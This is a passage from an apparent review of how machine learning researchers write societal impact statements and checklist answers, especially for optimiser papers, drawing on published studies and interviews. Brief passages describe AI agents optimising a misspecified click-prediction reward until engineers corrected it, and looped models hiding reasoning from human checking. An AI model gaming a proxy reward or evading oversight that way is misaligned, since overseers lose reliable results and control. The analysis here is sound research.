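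Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, studied the first year of the NeurIPS checklist. They searched the papers accepted in 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact" and "negative impact", and found a discussion of such impacts in 768 papers, or 33 per cent. A year earlier, when statements were required, 90 per cent of authors had written something that counted as one.

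Some of the fall could be due to the search, which misses any discussion that uses none of the phrases. The researchers read twelve of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no discussion of impact. In such a small sample, that result would be unsurprising even if a fifth of the other unmatched papers did discuss impact, but the share would then still be about half.

Liu and colleagues then coded a random sample of 231 discussions for agency, meaning whether authors seemed to think they had any control over identifying or reducing harm. Often authors wrote as if they had none. In 33 discussions, they attributed harm to "malicious" or "nefarious" users. In 41, they attributed it to applying the method to the wrong task or outside the conditions it was built for, and one group wrote that people could use its approach for purposes "beyond our control". Others blamed biased training data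 or a flawed model that theirs was built on. The malicious uses came from a short list. Authors repeatedly named deepfakes, fake news and surveillance, and some named biochemical weapons.

Liu and colleagues recommend considering well-intentioned users as well as bad actors, partly because the remedies differ. Restricting access to code may stop a bad actor, but a well-intentioned user needs to know where a method fails.

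Many authors passed the responsibility on to future work or to practitioners, whom they told to take "care" or use "caution" without explaining what to be careful about. Leaving it to practitioners is arguably reasonable for a general method, because hospital staff, for example, know their patients and an optimiser's developers do not. But the staff would need information they could act on, such as a description of the problems on which the optimiser converges badly.

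Other papers attributed possible harms to their subfield as a whole. One paper on clustering (sorting data into groups of similar items) acknowledged that clustering methods in general had potential problems with fairness and privacy, but predicted no problems from its own research beyond those already known. This is another form of the "nothing new" defence. If every paper on a class of methods uses it, none takes responsibility for the problems of that class.

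Very few authors compared benefits with harms. Authors described benefits in 84 of the 231 discussions (36 per cent), usually alongside harms, even though NeurIPS had asked only about harms. In two discussions, they claimed that the benefits were greater. In one of these, they predicted that advances in AI "will do more good than harm", so long as people steered the methods away from malicious applications. Liu and colleagues object that authors who reach this conclusion do not weigh benefits and harms thoroughly, and they ask for reasons and evidence.

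In 26 discussions, authors proposed a way to reduce the harm, and in five they had carried one out. One of the five is closely related to optimisers. Its authors named the environmental harm of training transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and their remedy was an approximation that greatly reduces the computation. In a paper about efficiency, the remedy can also be the main result, so providing one takes the authors no extra work.

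### What ethics reviewers replied

Liu and colleagues also analysed all 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. Those papers are the flagged ones that NeurIPS accepted, plus a few rejected ones whose authors agreed to publish their reviews. The ethics reviews of another 215 rejected papers remained private, so the public set probably under-represents the most serious objections.

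In 14 of the reviews, the reviewer saw the problem as belonging to a wider field, but these reviewers disagreed about what this meant for the paper in front of them. One, reviewing a method for generating images, thought that the ethical issues came entirely from the general topic, not from the paper's algorithmic advances, but that the paper inherited them by moving the field forward. Another noted that the potential for misuse was hardly unique to the kind of model under review, and saw no reason to reject the paper. In a third case, the authors had defended a method that needed a lot of data by replying, in effect, that every other method did too. The reviewer called this reply an important first step that did not address the core issues.

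An ethics reviewer called one paper a "very 'upstream' methodological contribution", which is a fair description of an optimiser. The reviewer accepted that concerns about society would come up more naturally in later, applied work, but still thought the paper would have benefited from some discussion of possible applications and their implications. A second ethics reviewer wrote more bluntly that the authors had largely ignored the negative implications. The authors disputed this, but then promised to expand their discussion to cover social robotics and surveillance.

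Reviewers recommended adding material in 64 of the 96 reviews and removing it in six. In 49 reviews they asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 26 they asked them to do something towards reducing it. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and agreed to at least some of the suggestions every time, but they were still waiting to hear whether NeurIPS would accept their papers.

### "No" and "not applicable" on a checklist

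Checklists have since produced much shorter answers. NeurIPS's 2024 guidelines, reprinted in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), tell authors who answer "No" to the question on broader impacts to explain why the paper leaves the subject out. *ModHiFi* (2025), a paper on finding the parts of a network that matter most for its predictions, answered "No" on the grounds that the work was foundational and not tied to any particular application. *PAC Reasoning* (2025), on making the reasoning of language models more efficient while limiting the loss in performance, also answered "No", but said only that the draft did not include a discussion of societal impacts, without explaining why.

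The largest count of recent checklist answers comes from language processing. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) extracted 73,922 answers from the checklists of 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a large conference in that field. They used software that included a language model, then compared 2,911 of the extracted items with the original documents and found three errors. The data are therefore probably accurate, but they are harder to interpret.

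Jinnath and Zhao report that 53 per cent of authors in the main track dismissed the potential risks of their work. The checklist question was "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?", and authors could answer "yes", "no" or "N/A". Jinnath and Zhao count 223 "no" answers, about 12 per cent of the 1,809 main-track papers, so most of the 53 per cent must have answered "N/A". It is safer to say that 53 per cent did not report discussing risks. The share who did discuss them may be lower than the remaining 47 per cent, because some authors who answered "yes" pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical matters.

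Jinnath and Zhao think a "no" on risks shows neglect, and some of their evidence supports them. Authors who gave that answer left the explanation blank 17 per cent of the time, more often than on any other question. On a question about whether they had reported their use of AI assistants, the figure was 3 per cent. The authors evidently understood the form, and put more effort into defending their use of a writing tool than into explaining why they had not discussed risks.

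But "no" is also the truthful answer for an author who considered the risks and found none worth discussing. That answer might be reasonable in a paper on training a grammar parser slightly faster and negligent in one on inferring people's political views from their posts. Jinnath and Zhao did not try to find out which kind of "no" is more common, which would require reading the papers and deciding what risks each one carried. They argue that every model carries risks inherited from earlier models. If so, no author could correctly omit the subject, but the argument would justify a standard warning in every paper at least as well as a careful discussion in each.

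Jinnath and Zhao also examined 2,074 explanations that main-track authors gave, or should have given, for answering "no" to any question on the checklist. They classed 44.9 per cent as inadequate. In 213 cases the space was empty, and in 721 the explanation had ten words or fewer. The researchers admit that word count is a weak test of the explanations that were written. For example, "The update rule is generic and has no particular application" has ten words and would fail, though it gives a relevant reason, while the *PAC Reasoning* justification has sixteen and would pass.

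The researchers give two different figures for checklists that contradict themselves, for instance where authors answered that they had created no data or code and then that they had documented it. The figure is 6 per cent of all checklists in the abstract, but 281 of the 1,809 main-track papers, or 15.5 per cent, in the body, which also breaks it down by section of the checklist. Including the conference's other track, Findings, would not account for the lower figure, because the rate there is 18.1 per cent and the combined rate would be nearly 17 per cent. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy, and 15.5 per cent is the better figure for the main track. None of the contradictions involves the question on risks, which has no parent question to contradict, but they do suggest that a fair number of authors filled in the form quickly.

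Longer statements in the same field can be just as uninformative. Karamolegkou and colleagues gathered 1,580 ethics statements from language-processing papers published in 2022 and 2023. Two annotators sorted them into types with substantial agreement (0.77, where 1 is perfect). The most common type was the disclaimer, in which authors typically wrote that they followed the code of ethics, had paid their annotators fairly or had no ethical concerns. In more than a third of the papers, authors identified no ethical issue. The issues they named most often were bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxicity and environmental impact.

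Very few papers at language-processing conferences present a general optimiser, so neither study shows how researchers who develop optimisers fill in checklists. NeurIPS also publishes its checklists, and a similar count of those, split by subject area, would be far more useful.

### The template sentence

No one appears to have published a count of how many ICML papers from 2024 to 2026 use the template sentence. A count would be relatively easy to make, because the wording is fixed, apart from the small correction to its grammar, and the accepted papers are public. Searching a few thousand files would give the rate, and sorting the papers by subject would show whether papers on optimisers use the sentence more than others do.

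*Tool-Genesis* (2026), which presents a benchmark for testing whether language models can create their own tools, has a section headed "Impact Statement" that contains ICML's unedited template instructions, including the reminder that a statement is required and the suggested wording in quotation marks. Nobody had yet decided whether that wording suited the work. One such slip in a draft is little evidence about other authors, who may have thought hard before using the same sentence.

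### Changing the words or the research

Authors can write a better statement without doing anything else differently. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, investigated this by following papers from one submission to the next. They used ICLR because it publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Reviewers had flagged 2,498 of 47,893 submissions for ethics review, and 1,857 of those were later rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched for new versions of these 1,857 papers, checked the likely matches by hand and ended up with 446. For each, they compared the parts of the two versions that the reviewer's concern affected.

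Nishi and colleagues saw no change related to the concern in 217 cases. In 153, the authors had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding limitations or a discussion of harm. The authors had altered the methods or procedures in only the other 76 (17 per cent), for example by removing identifying details from data or adding a safety evaluation. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. This casts some doubt on the agreeable replies that Liu and colleagues collected at NeurIPS, since nobody has checked what authors there did after a rejection.

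The 17 per cent could overstate or understate what the flags achieved. Some authors may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons, and others may have abandoned a project because of the flag, leaving no new version to find. For a paper on a general method, rewording may be all that a reviewer could reasonably ask. If the objection to an optimiser is that somebody could use it to train a deepfake model, no obvious change to the update rule would help.

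Nishi and colleagues did not judge whether each flag was justified. Some of the 217 groups that changed nothing may have ignored a serious problem, and others may have rightly thought the reviewer was mistaken. Comparing the two versions of a paper would not show which had happened.

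## What individual papers on optimisers and other general methods say

Counts of opt-outs and keywords do not show whether an author's reasoning is sound, so this section examines individual papers closely. They include an optimiser paper from 2020, papers from 2025 and 2026 on optimisers, black-box optimisation and more efficient training, and, for comparison, two studies of how language models work internally. The group is small and hand-picked to cover a range of reasons, so it cannot show how common any reason is. Most of the recent papers are preprints (papers posted online, often before review) with a completed NeurIPS checklist attached, which does not mean that NeurIPS accepted them.

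### The application decides

*AdaBelief Optimizer* (Zhuang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) changes how Adam scales each weight's step. Adam divides the step by the typical size of the weight's recent gradients, whereas AdaBelief divides it by how far those gradients typically are from their running average. AdaBelief therefore takes long steps when the gradient is steady and short ones when it varies a lot. For example, if a weight's gradient is 1 at every step, Adam's divisor stays at 1 while AdaBelief's shrinks towards 0, which makes the step much longer.

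According to the four-sentence impact statement in the published AdaBelief paper, the optimiser works for any model whose gradients can be estimated, and so can boost the development and application of deep learning. The statement lists no harms. It describes the work as mainly theoretical and its social impact as "mainly determined by each application rather than by optimizer".

The kind of impact an optimiser has depends on the application, since the same update rule can train a model to detect tumours or to forge photographs. But how much of either happens depends partly on how much training costs and how reliable it is. The AdaBelief paper says its optimiser would increase the use of deep learning, yet attributes the consequences of that increase to the applications.

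Calling the work mainly theoretical is also odd, because Zhuang and colleagues tested AdaBelief on image classification, language modelling and image generation, and the reviewers liked the experiments better than the theory. In the three reviews that NeurIPS published as *AdaBelief Optimizer* (2020), one reviewer called part of the mathematical analysis routine and another had found many problems in the theorems.

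The image-generation experiment used a generative adversarial network, which pairs an image generator with a second network that tries to spot its fakes. In their abstract, Zhuang and colleagues report that training with AdaBelief produced better images than training with a well-tuned Adam. AdaBelief therefore fits both of the deepfake examples that NeurIPS now gives, the better generative model and the generic optimiser. The test images were thumbnails of animals and vehicles that would not have deceived anyone, so a long warning would have been excessive, but the paper could have included one sentence on the risks of image generation, since the authors had tested that use themselves.

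None of the three reviews of *AdaBelief Optimizer* (NeurIPS 2020) mentions its impact statement. In the meta-review, the senior reviewer recommended acceptance partly because AdaBelief might become a "new standard method in deep learning". One reviewer was less impressed and called the change obvious to try. That remark suggests a better argument for a small impact than the one the authors used. If somebody else would soon have published the same change, the paper made little difference, good or bad. But authors can hardly argue this while asking reviewers to accept the method as new.

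Kim, Shin and colleagues gave much the same reason six years later for *NorMuon* (2025), a method built on a newer optimiser called Muon. *NorMuon* explains that Muon keeps a running total of recent gradients, as momentum methods do, but stores each layer's total as a matrix, or grid of numbers, and orthogonalises it before taking the step. This makes the update about equally strong in every direction. Suppose a layer has four weights in a two-by-two grid, and the accumulated gradient is 10 at the top left, 0.1 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. Ordinary momentum would move the first weight a hundred times as far as the second. Muon replaces both numbers with roughly 1, so the two weights move about equally far.

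The Muon optimiser strengthens noise along with useful movement, so the weights can zigzag. In *AMUSE*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) reduce the zigzags by measuring the gradient at points that move closer to a running average of the weights as training goes on. Their method also removes the need to plan in advance how the step size should shrink. On the NeurIPS checklist, they answered "N/A" to the question on broader impacts because the impact depends on the application.

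"N/A" here means that the work has no impact, not that its impact varies from one application to the next. Kim and colleagues also knew that the first application was likely to be pretraining large language models. Their introduction shows that Muon matters by listing models that companies have already pretrained with it, including Kimi K2 and K3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, and they report that AMUSE needs fewer steps than Muon in a smaller test of the same kind. They could have started a discussion of impact with cheaper pretraining of general-purpose language models. Or they could have answered "No" and cited NeurIPS's exception for generic algorithms, which describes AMUSE almost word for word.

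### No impact exists

Other authors deny that their work has any impact. *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* (2026) presents a way to pretrain large language models faster. Its authors answered "N/A" and wrote, "There is no societal impact of our work performed." But the method would have an impact if people used it to train models faster.

Several short answers address a different question from the one asked. *Closed-Form Last Layer Optimization* (2025), which computes the weights of a network's last layer directly with a formula, justifies "N/A" by saying that its authors conduct "no societally harmful research". That describes their conduct during the project, which the checklist covers in the previous item, on the code of ethics. *Dispelling the Curse of Singularities in Neural Network Optimizations* (2026) says that it "does not appear to discuss"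 societal impacts because it emphasises a technical advance. This wording is oddly tentative for a paper describing itself, and the justification is a reason to answer "No", since it explains only why the discussion is missing.

*Geometrically Principled Randomized Optimization for Efficient LLM Training* (2025) justifies its "N/A" on societal impact by calling the work foundational, but it also leaves further investigation of how to preserve safety for later. These positions conflict, because if the optimiser raises a question of safety, "N/A" is the wrong answer.

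The remaining denials give reasons that deserve a fuller reply. *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) supplies data for training models that choose hyperparameters, the settings such as step size that are normally fixed before training. Because these models learn to imitate existing black-box optimisation methods, the authors anticipate no societal impact. This repeats the "nothing new" defence, which confuses novelty with impact. An imitation can matter a great deal if it uses fewer resources or is easier to use than the original, and there is little practical reason to train one that offers neither advantage.

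*GEAR* (2026) presents a global solver, which looks for the best settings anywhere in the permitted range, whereas a simpler method might stop at the best ones nearby. The solver runs on graphics processors and uses linear bounds on the function it is optimising. The paper answers "N/A" to the checklist question on the grounds that it introduces no model or dataset with direct claims about deployment in society. But the question is about effects, and a solver can have effects that its authors never claimed. Engineers use solvers of this general type to plan power grids and chemical plants, where a better answer saves fuel. If introducing no model or dataset were enough to justify "N/A", almost every algorithm would be exempt from the question.

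*Understanding Schedule-Free Methods in Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) contains the most convincing denial of societal impact. Kim and colleagues prove how quickly an existing family of optimisers converges and whether it escapes saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall. They expect no direct societal impact because the work is theoretical. People could already use these optimisers, and the paper mentions that one of them had won a track of a 2024 competition for training methods. The proofs might persuade a few cautious users to switch, but they do not make anything newly possible or cheaper.

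### Efficiency is the benefit

*DORA* (2026) presents an asynchronous system for training language models by reinforcement learning, in which one part of the job can proceed without waiting for another to finish. The authors report training up to 2.12 times as fast. On the checklist, they answer "Yes" and write that the work "directly reduces the energy consumption and carbon footprint" of large industrial uses of AI.

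The conclusion depends on two further assumptions. The first is that a faster job uses proportionally less energy. Asynchronous systems save time largely by keeping otherwise idle machines busy, and busy machines draw more power. If a job took half as long but average power rose by half, it would use 75 per cent of the original energy, not 50 per cent. The second is that the company switches off the machines it has freed. If it starts another training run on them, its total consumption does not fall. The checklist question also asks about negative impacts, but the justification mentions none. It refers readers to "subsection ??", a broken cross-reference.

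*Near-Optimality of Contrastive Divergence Algorithms* (2025), which analyses a method for fitting statistical models whose exact probabilities would take too long to compute, does state the missing assumption. Its authors write that progress on statistical efficiency could make machine learning cheaper to run, which, "all else left equal", could be a positive impact. The quoted phrase assumes that people would do nothing differently once computation is cheaper. Despite naming this possible benefit, the authors chose "N/A", apparently because their work matched none of the checklist's examples of harm, which leave out energy use.

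*Know What You Need* (2026) gives a fuller statement. It proposes a more efficient form of activation checkpointing, which saves memory during training by storing only some of the intermediate results needed to calculate gradients and recomputing the others. The authors describe the main impact as a reduction in the computing and energy needed to train large models. They add that more efficient training may also make it easier to train larger models, including some for harmful or poorly governed uses. They see no direct path to harm beyond this "generic dual-use effect", meaning that the same technology can serve good and bad ends.

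This is more open than the direct-path rule requires. It also correctly identifies cheaper training as the source of both the benefit and the harm. But the effects depend on what people do with the saving. Energy use falls if they train the same models as before, and the harm arises if they train models they could not previously have afforded. A method that saved a fifth of the energy in every run would save nothing overall if people trained a quarter more. Some users could respond one way and some the other. By calling the energy saving the primary impact, the authors imply that the first response will be larger, but they offer no evidence for that.

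### The risks belong to the field

Some authors accept that their field is risky but see hardly any risk in their own paper. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that pass their internal state through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding layers. In three of the four models examined closely, the state soon settled into a repeating cycle.

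On the checklist, the authors call the impact of this work negligible, and they explain in an appendix that they introduce no new models or techniques. They also warn there that their field has "a clear negative outcome that must be avoided". Current reasoning models usually write out intermediate steps in words, which people can read and check. A looped model can do that work in its internal numbers instead, so people lose some of their ability to see and control how it reached an answer. The authors want more research on keeping that control before anyone deploys such systems at scale.

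Blayney and colleagues' warning is unusually useful compared with a remark that any method could end up in the wrong hands, because they identify a particular loss, explain how it would come about and name what should happen first. The harm doesn't require a malicious user, since it follows from the technology working as its designers intend.

Their judgement that their own paper's net effect is negligible is less well supported. They offer practical guidance on designing looped models, including which arrangements of layers keep them stable, and hope to help further development. If the guidance works, it brings the outcome they fear a little closer. But a better understanding of what happens inside the loops could also help people keep control of the models, a benefit they do not claim in the appendix. The net effect could well be small, but calling it negligible requires some idea of the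 size of the benefit and the harm, or at least a reason to think that neither is large. The absence of a new model or technique is only a partial reason, because the paper contains design advice.

Researchers doing similar work can answer quite differently. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined existing ordinary, unlooped language models and found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly cancels what the previous layer added. They answered "N/A" because they did not believe the work had direct societal impacts, although they say in their introduction that research of this type has led to new techniques for building, monitoring and controlling language models. Only one of the two groups wrote a warning, perhaps because looped models carry a specific danger that ordinary ones do not. But both groups studied existing models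 and could have discussed what people could do with a better understanding of them.

ICML's template sentence also assigns the consequences to the field, without naming any. *NorMuon*, a version of Muon designed to be more efficient and scalable, can be used to test the wording, though the test implies nothing about what the NorMuon authors wrote. It appeared at ICML in 2026, according to the references in *Survey of Optimizers* (2026). The template would be accurate for NorMuon, but it would be just as accurate for an optimiser that saved nothing, so a reader could not use it to tell an important method from a trivial one. The sentence also contains no argument to check, only a statement of what the authors feel they must highlight.

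### Risks named but not weighed

A "Yes" on the checklist can mean very little by itself. *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-Optimizing LLM Training Configurations* (2026), which uses model-guided black-box search to choose settings for training language models, justifies its "Yes" by saying that an impact statement is in the appendix. *Greedy Alignment Principle for Optimizer Hyperparameter Selection* (2025) justifies its "Yes" by saying that the main paper has a section on broader impact. Someone counting checklist answers would learn where these discussions are but nothing about their reasoning.

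*Train at Moving Edge* (2026), on choosing which problems to give a reasoning model during training, has a more informative entry. It points to a discussion of benefits for training cost, energy use and access to research, and of "general risks associated with stronger LLM capabilities". The benefits are specific to a method that saves computation, while the risks would apply to any paper that made language models better, which makes the two hard to weigh against each other.

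In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) list specific risks that they admit they have not discussed. They describe a system at Meta in which AI agents improve the model that ranks search suggestions. An agent proposes a change to the model's code, trains the new version, reads its score and keeps the change if the score has improved enough. This is black-box optimisation with code changes instead of numerical settings, applied to a specific search platform that handles more than a billion requests a day. The agents tried 1,097 changes in one campaign and kept 325. In a test on live traffic, the resulting model increased the number of searches by 0.23 per cent, plus or minus 0.15.

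In their section on broader impact, Li and colleagues predict that such agents will not replace engineers but will shift their work from carrying out experiments to directing them. They recommend checking agents' results on live or held-out data, logging every decision and keeping humans accountable. They nevertheless answer "No" on the checklist, explaining that the section does not yet discuss risks in comparable detail. The risks they name are reward misspecification, adaptive overfitting, unsafe changes to the model, greater use of computing and disparate effects on different users. NeurIPS asks for an explanation with a "No", but Li and colleagues list what is missing without saying why.

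The omission is more puzzling because the rest of the paper contains evidence on most of these risks. For example, the first version of the project had a misspecified reward, meaning that the system's score did not match what people wanted from it. The agents pursued a measure of click prediction that gave too much weight to results anyone could have predicted, and their apparent improvements did not reliably carry over to real users. The engineers noticed and changed the score.

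Adaptive overfitting occurs when repeated tuning against the same test data produces gains that exist only on those data. Li and colleagues scored all 1,097 candidates on fixed evaluation sets, which risked this kind of overfitting, and they caution that the 325 acceptances are only decisions made during a search. The live test is a good check on the final model, but it does not show which individual changes helped.

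The new model made the search page slower to appear, which is an example of an unsafe change. The slowdown is a mild problem, but worse ones could get through in the same way, because the agents' score measured only the quality of the ranking. According to the paper, an agent with such a score does not reveal this kind of trade-off on its own.

Li and colleagues also report using about 360,000 GPU-hours over 31 days, though not in their discussion of impact. They could easily have added a rough energy estimate. If each processor drew 0.7 kilowatts, a plausible figure for a modern training chip, the computation used about 250 megawatt-hours, excluding cooling. They give only the average result for everyone in the test, and an average gain as small as 0.23 per cent could easily hide losses for some groups of users.

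The claim that more searching is a benefit also needs an argument. People may search more because the suggestions are useful, or because their first search did not find what they wanted. Measures of what users did after searching improved, which supports the first explanation. But engagement primarily benefits the platform, and the paper does not explain how much users benefit.

Li and colleagues come closest to comparing a benefit with a drawback, in their discussion of the slower page. They write that the launch accepted a measurable delay in return for the gain in engagement, but they give a figure only for the gain, so readers cannot judge whether the trade was a good one. The statements on AdaBelief, activation checkpointing and looped models do not quantify any harm, and so give no way to compare it with the benefit. These papers give many figures for steps saved, speed gained and image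 quality, but none for effects on society.

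## What researchers say when they are asked about impact statements

Surveys and interviews can find out how long a researcher spent on a two-line impact statement and whether they thought the question sensible, which the statement itself doesn't show. However, people who agree to take part tend to care about the subject already. Nobody appears to have surveyed optimisation researchers separately. The nearest substitute is the answers given in broader studies by some theorists and some people who build tools for other researchers.

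### An hour or two, close to the deadline

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports a survey of researchers from the first year that NeurIPS required impact statements. Abuhamad and Rheault, who both worked at the Montreal company Element AI, circulated an anonymous questionnaire through Slack channels, email lists and social media, and 50 people completed it. About 37 of them had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year, most often in deep learning or theory, so the figures on writing a statement come from a very small group of volunteers.

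The great majority of these authors spent less than two hours on the statement, and almost half did not find it challenging. About 84 per cent wrote it with help only from their co-authors. The other 16 per cent, about six people, took a different approach, such as asking for outside help. More than three quarters believed that reviewers had ignored the statements, and nearly 90 per cent thought it was unclear how reviewers would judge them. Authors who expect their statements to be ignored have little reason to spend long on them, and most of those who spent less than an hour had their papers accepted anyway.

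This may partly explain the short statements and opt-outs that Ashurst and colleagues found in theory and optimisation. Researchers in those areas may have had little to say, but they may also have thought that their statements would make no difference.

For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 researchers from 12 technology companies, recruiting them through personal contacts, email lists and recommendations from other participants. Sixteen said they started considering a conference's impact statement only when the deadline was close.

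### A needless burden or a useful prompt

Some of Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents resented having to write impact statements. One called the task "one more burden that falls on the shoulders of already overworked researchers". Another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Some felt their theoretical work was so far from any practical use that they could only speculate about its effects. Abuhamad and Rheault do not report how many people held each view.

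The theorists' complaint deserves to be taken seriously, because someone who proves that an optimiser converges may know no more than any other reader about who will use it. Their guess adds nothing and could mislead readers who take it for expertise. Writing the statements also takes a lot of time in total. NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions in 2020, and if each statement took an hour and a half, authors spent about 13,500 hours on them, or more than seven years of full-time work.

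An hour and a half spent on an impact statement is very little compared with the months that go into most papers, and some respondents thought it well spent. One wrote that the requirement "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". Theorists did not seem unusually hostile. When the survey asked whether "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, 56 per cent of respondents said no and 44 per cent said yes, while those who listed theory among their subjects split evenly. Respondents who said no did not necessarily oppose having a requirement, since they could have wanted authors to discuss harm under a narrower heading.

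Deng and colleagues saw a few people change their minds once they had specific questions to answer. A computational biologist had dismissed the subject because the only harm they could think of was bioweapons, which seemed too difficult to build and too likely to attract the government's attention. A virtual reality researcher at a financial technology company had trusted regulators and the company's lawyers to deal with any harm. While answering the questions, both identified ways that people could accidentally misuse their research and agreed that this was worth writing down. These examples support the view that the task can prompt useful thought, but both researchers worked on fairly specific applications, so the examples do not show that a theorist would find anything comparable.

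Respondents to the 2020 survey most wanted examples of impact statements, which 92 per cent said would have helped. Guidelines came second, including guidance on when a statement might not apply. Guidance on opting out would have suited both camps, because a theorist who knew that an opt-out was acceptable could have written one quickly.

### Why researchers put it off

For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American research universities about the unintended consequences of their work. Half were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, half were professors, and nine of the 20 worked mainly in artificial intelligence. The team chose whom to email by reading researchers' web pages and publications. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes.

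All 20 researchers interviewed by Do and colleagues said they should consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen their own work produce some. Yet none routinely considered them before something went wrong or a form required it. Ten said they spent too little time on this, and another four said they spent none. Do and colleagues warn that participants may have exaggerated their concern, since few people would tell an interviewer that their work's effects on society do not matter. The admissions of neglect are more believable than the unanimous support because they reflect badly on the participants.

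The interviewees said they had no established method for anticipating consequences, and none had used existing aids such as Envisioning Cards, a deck of prompts for thinking about a technology's effects on different people. Junior researchers relied on their supervisors to spot problems, while some professors assumed that students had learnt to do this in ethics courses. Many interviewees wanted collaborators from more varied backgrounds, who might notice what they had missed. Universities reward publications, so stopping to think about consequences felt like falling behind. One doctoral student said that technical and theoretical problems counted as hurdles in a project but unintended consequences never did.

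Many researchers also misunderstood the question. Some of Do and colleagues' interviewees relied on institutional review boards to catch harm to society, which is outside those boards' remit. In Deng and colleagues' interviews, 23 of the 25 researchers, including some who worked on responsible AI, confused the effects of research on society with honest conduct and the protection of participants. This confusion could explain some checklist answers. *Closed-Form Last Layer Optimization*, for example, justifies "N/A" by saying that no harmful research was done. Someone who reads the question as an accusation of misconduct will naturally deny it, which is especially easy for an optimiser paper with no human subjects.

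### "Tools for other researchers"

Do and colleagues interviewed only people whose applied work had led, or could lead, to systems that the public uses. This excluded most theorists by design, and they suspect that researchers further from applications would answer differently. Their study covers theorists mainly through other people's descriptions. A professor of language processing said that some people in machine learning intend to "focus on algorithms and not worry about social issues". This is a colleague's impression, and those people might have explained their reasons more sympathetically.

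Even so, these applied researchers often gave the reasons one might expect from theorists. Many thought their work was too early or too obscure to do much harm. One language-processing researcher said that anyone who wanted to generate fake news at scale "probably wouldn't even have used our model". That may well be true, in which case the model would add little to the harm that would have happened without it. But Do and colleagues had picked these researchers because their work was close to public use. If even they felt remote from its consequences, a theorist's feeling of remoteness is weak evidence that the theorist's work is remote from harm.

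Two of the people Deng and colleagues interviewed did work closer to developing optimisers. One worked on making graphics algorithms more efficient and saw no need to think about society, because the results were "tools for other researchers" and customers did not use them directly. The other, an experienced reinforcement learning researcher, described a team that began looking into what could go wrong only when its work moved from theory into products.

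Many participants believed that research affects society only through products, and some thought the product teams should be responsible for the harm. Yet researchers often could not find out what those teams were doing. One worked closely with product teams but said that non-disclosure agreements inside the company kept researchers from knowing whether the teams would adopt their work. Someone who publishes an optimiser is likely to know even less, since strangers can use the method without telling anyone.

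Researchers in less general fields also defend their work by saying that any tool can do harm. Van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, surveyed a mailing list of 400 to 500 researchers who work on software that writes text. Only 23 replied. One said the risk of malicious use was not specific to the field, and another called the question ridiculous, comparing it to asking about the negative effects of matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. Other respondents to the same question named specific harms, such as scams, disinformation and texts designed to manipulate people. The hammer comparison would suit an optimiser better, but its use here suggests that researchers make it even when their tool has well-known harmful uses. Some respondents also wanted to require authors to think about such uses or to explain the risks of their work.

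### A template with sixteen questions

Deng and colleagues used their interviews to design a longer form, the Societal Impact Assessment template. The 25 researchers tried successive drafts on papers they had already published. Sixteen people with experience of impact assessments or responsible computing, mostly contacts of the three designers, also criticised the drafts.

The template begins with a video, which explains that the form is not about protecting the participants in a study. Researchers then work through 16 questions in four sections:

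1. They describe the project in plain language and list what they will release, such as a paper, code or data, and to whom.
2. They describe the intended uses, especially in their company's products.
3. They identify the people and organisations that the work could affect, and describe the best outcome for each. They then list the work's limitations and the harms that could follow from accidental misapplication, from deliberate abuse, and from using the work as intended. They can answer these parts in any order.
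4. They judge how likely and how large each harm is, whether it would fall on a few people or many, and when it would occur. They choose which harms to deal with first, plan a response, and consider how to encourage others to act if they cannot act themselves.

The third section covers harm from intended use, as with the advertising firm's click predictor, as well as misuse. In the fourth, an optimiser's author would have to judge separately how likely a harmful use is and how much the optimiser contributes to the harm, which are easy to confuse. For example, somebody will almost certainly use a popular optimiser to train a deepfake model, but the optimiser's contribution to the resulting harm may be tiny. The form provides no way to measure that contribution.

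One expert accepted that researchers could pass responsibility to someone else, as long as they stated clearly whose job it was. By that standard, researchers who write that the impact depends on the application would also need to say who is responsible for it.

Deng and colleagues tested the form on 15 research interns at one large American technology company, who had a week to complete it for a current project. The interns spent between 25 and 150 minutes on it, with an average of a little over 80. Fourteen of the 15 thought it could help them draft an impact statement, and 12 said it had strengthened their belief that they should consider the harms of their research. One intern working on technology for blind people had expected to find no negative impact, but found some and planned to change the design.

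All 15 said they would recommend the template to others, but only seven agreed they would use it again, which suggests that some of the praise was politeness. Several found the form too long, and one intern said they would need an incentive to fill it in for other projects.

The two interns in the most mathematical areas had different experiences. One, who worked on reinforcement learning theory, found most of the third section inapplicable because only a small group of theorists could use the results. This intern spent 25 minutes and wrote 147 words, less than anyone else in both time and length, but still planned to use the template in future. The other, who gave their area as mathematics, spent an hour, wrote 702 words, and was among those who said the exercise had made their research more rigorous or suggested new directions. Two people are too few to show whether theorists benefit, but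 the second intern's response shows that an author working on a mathematical subject can still find something to write.

### Questions for each research area

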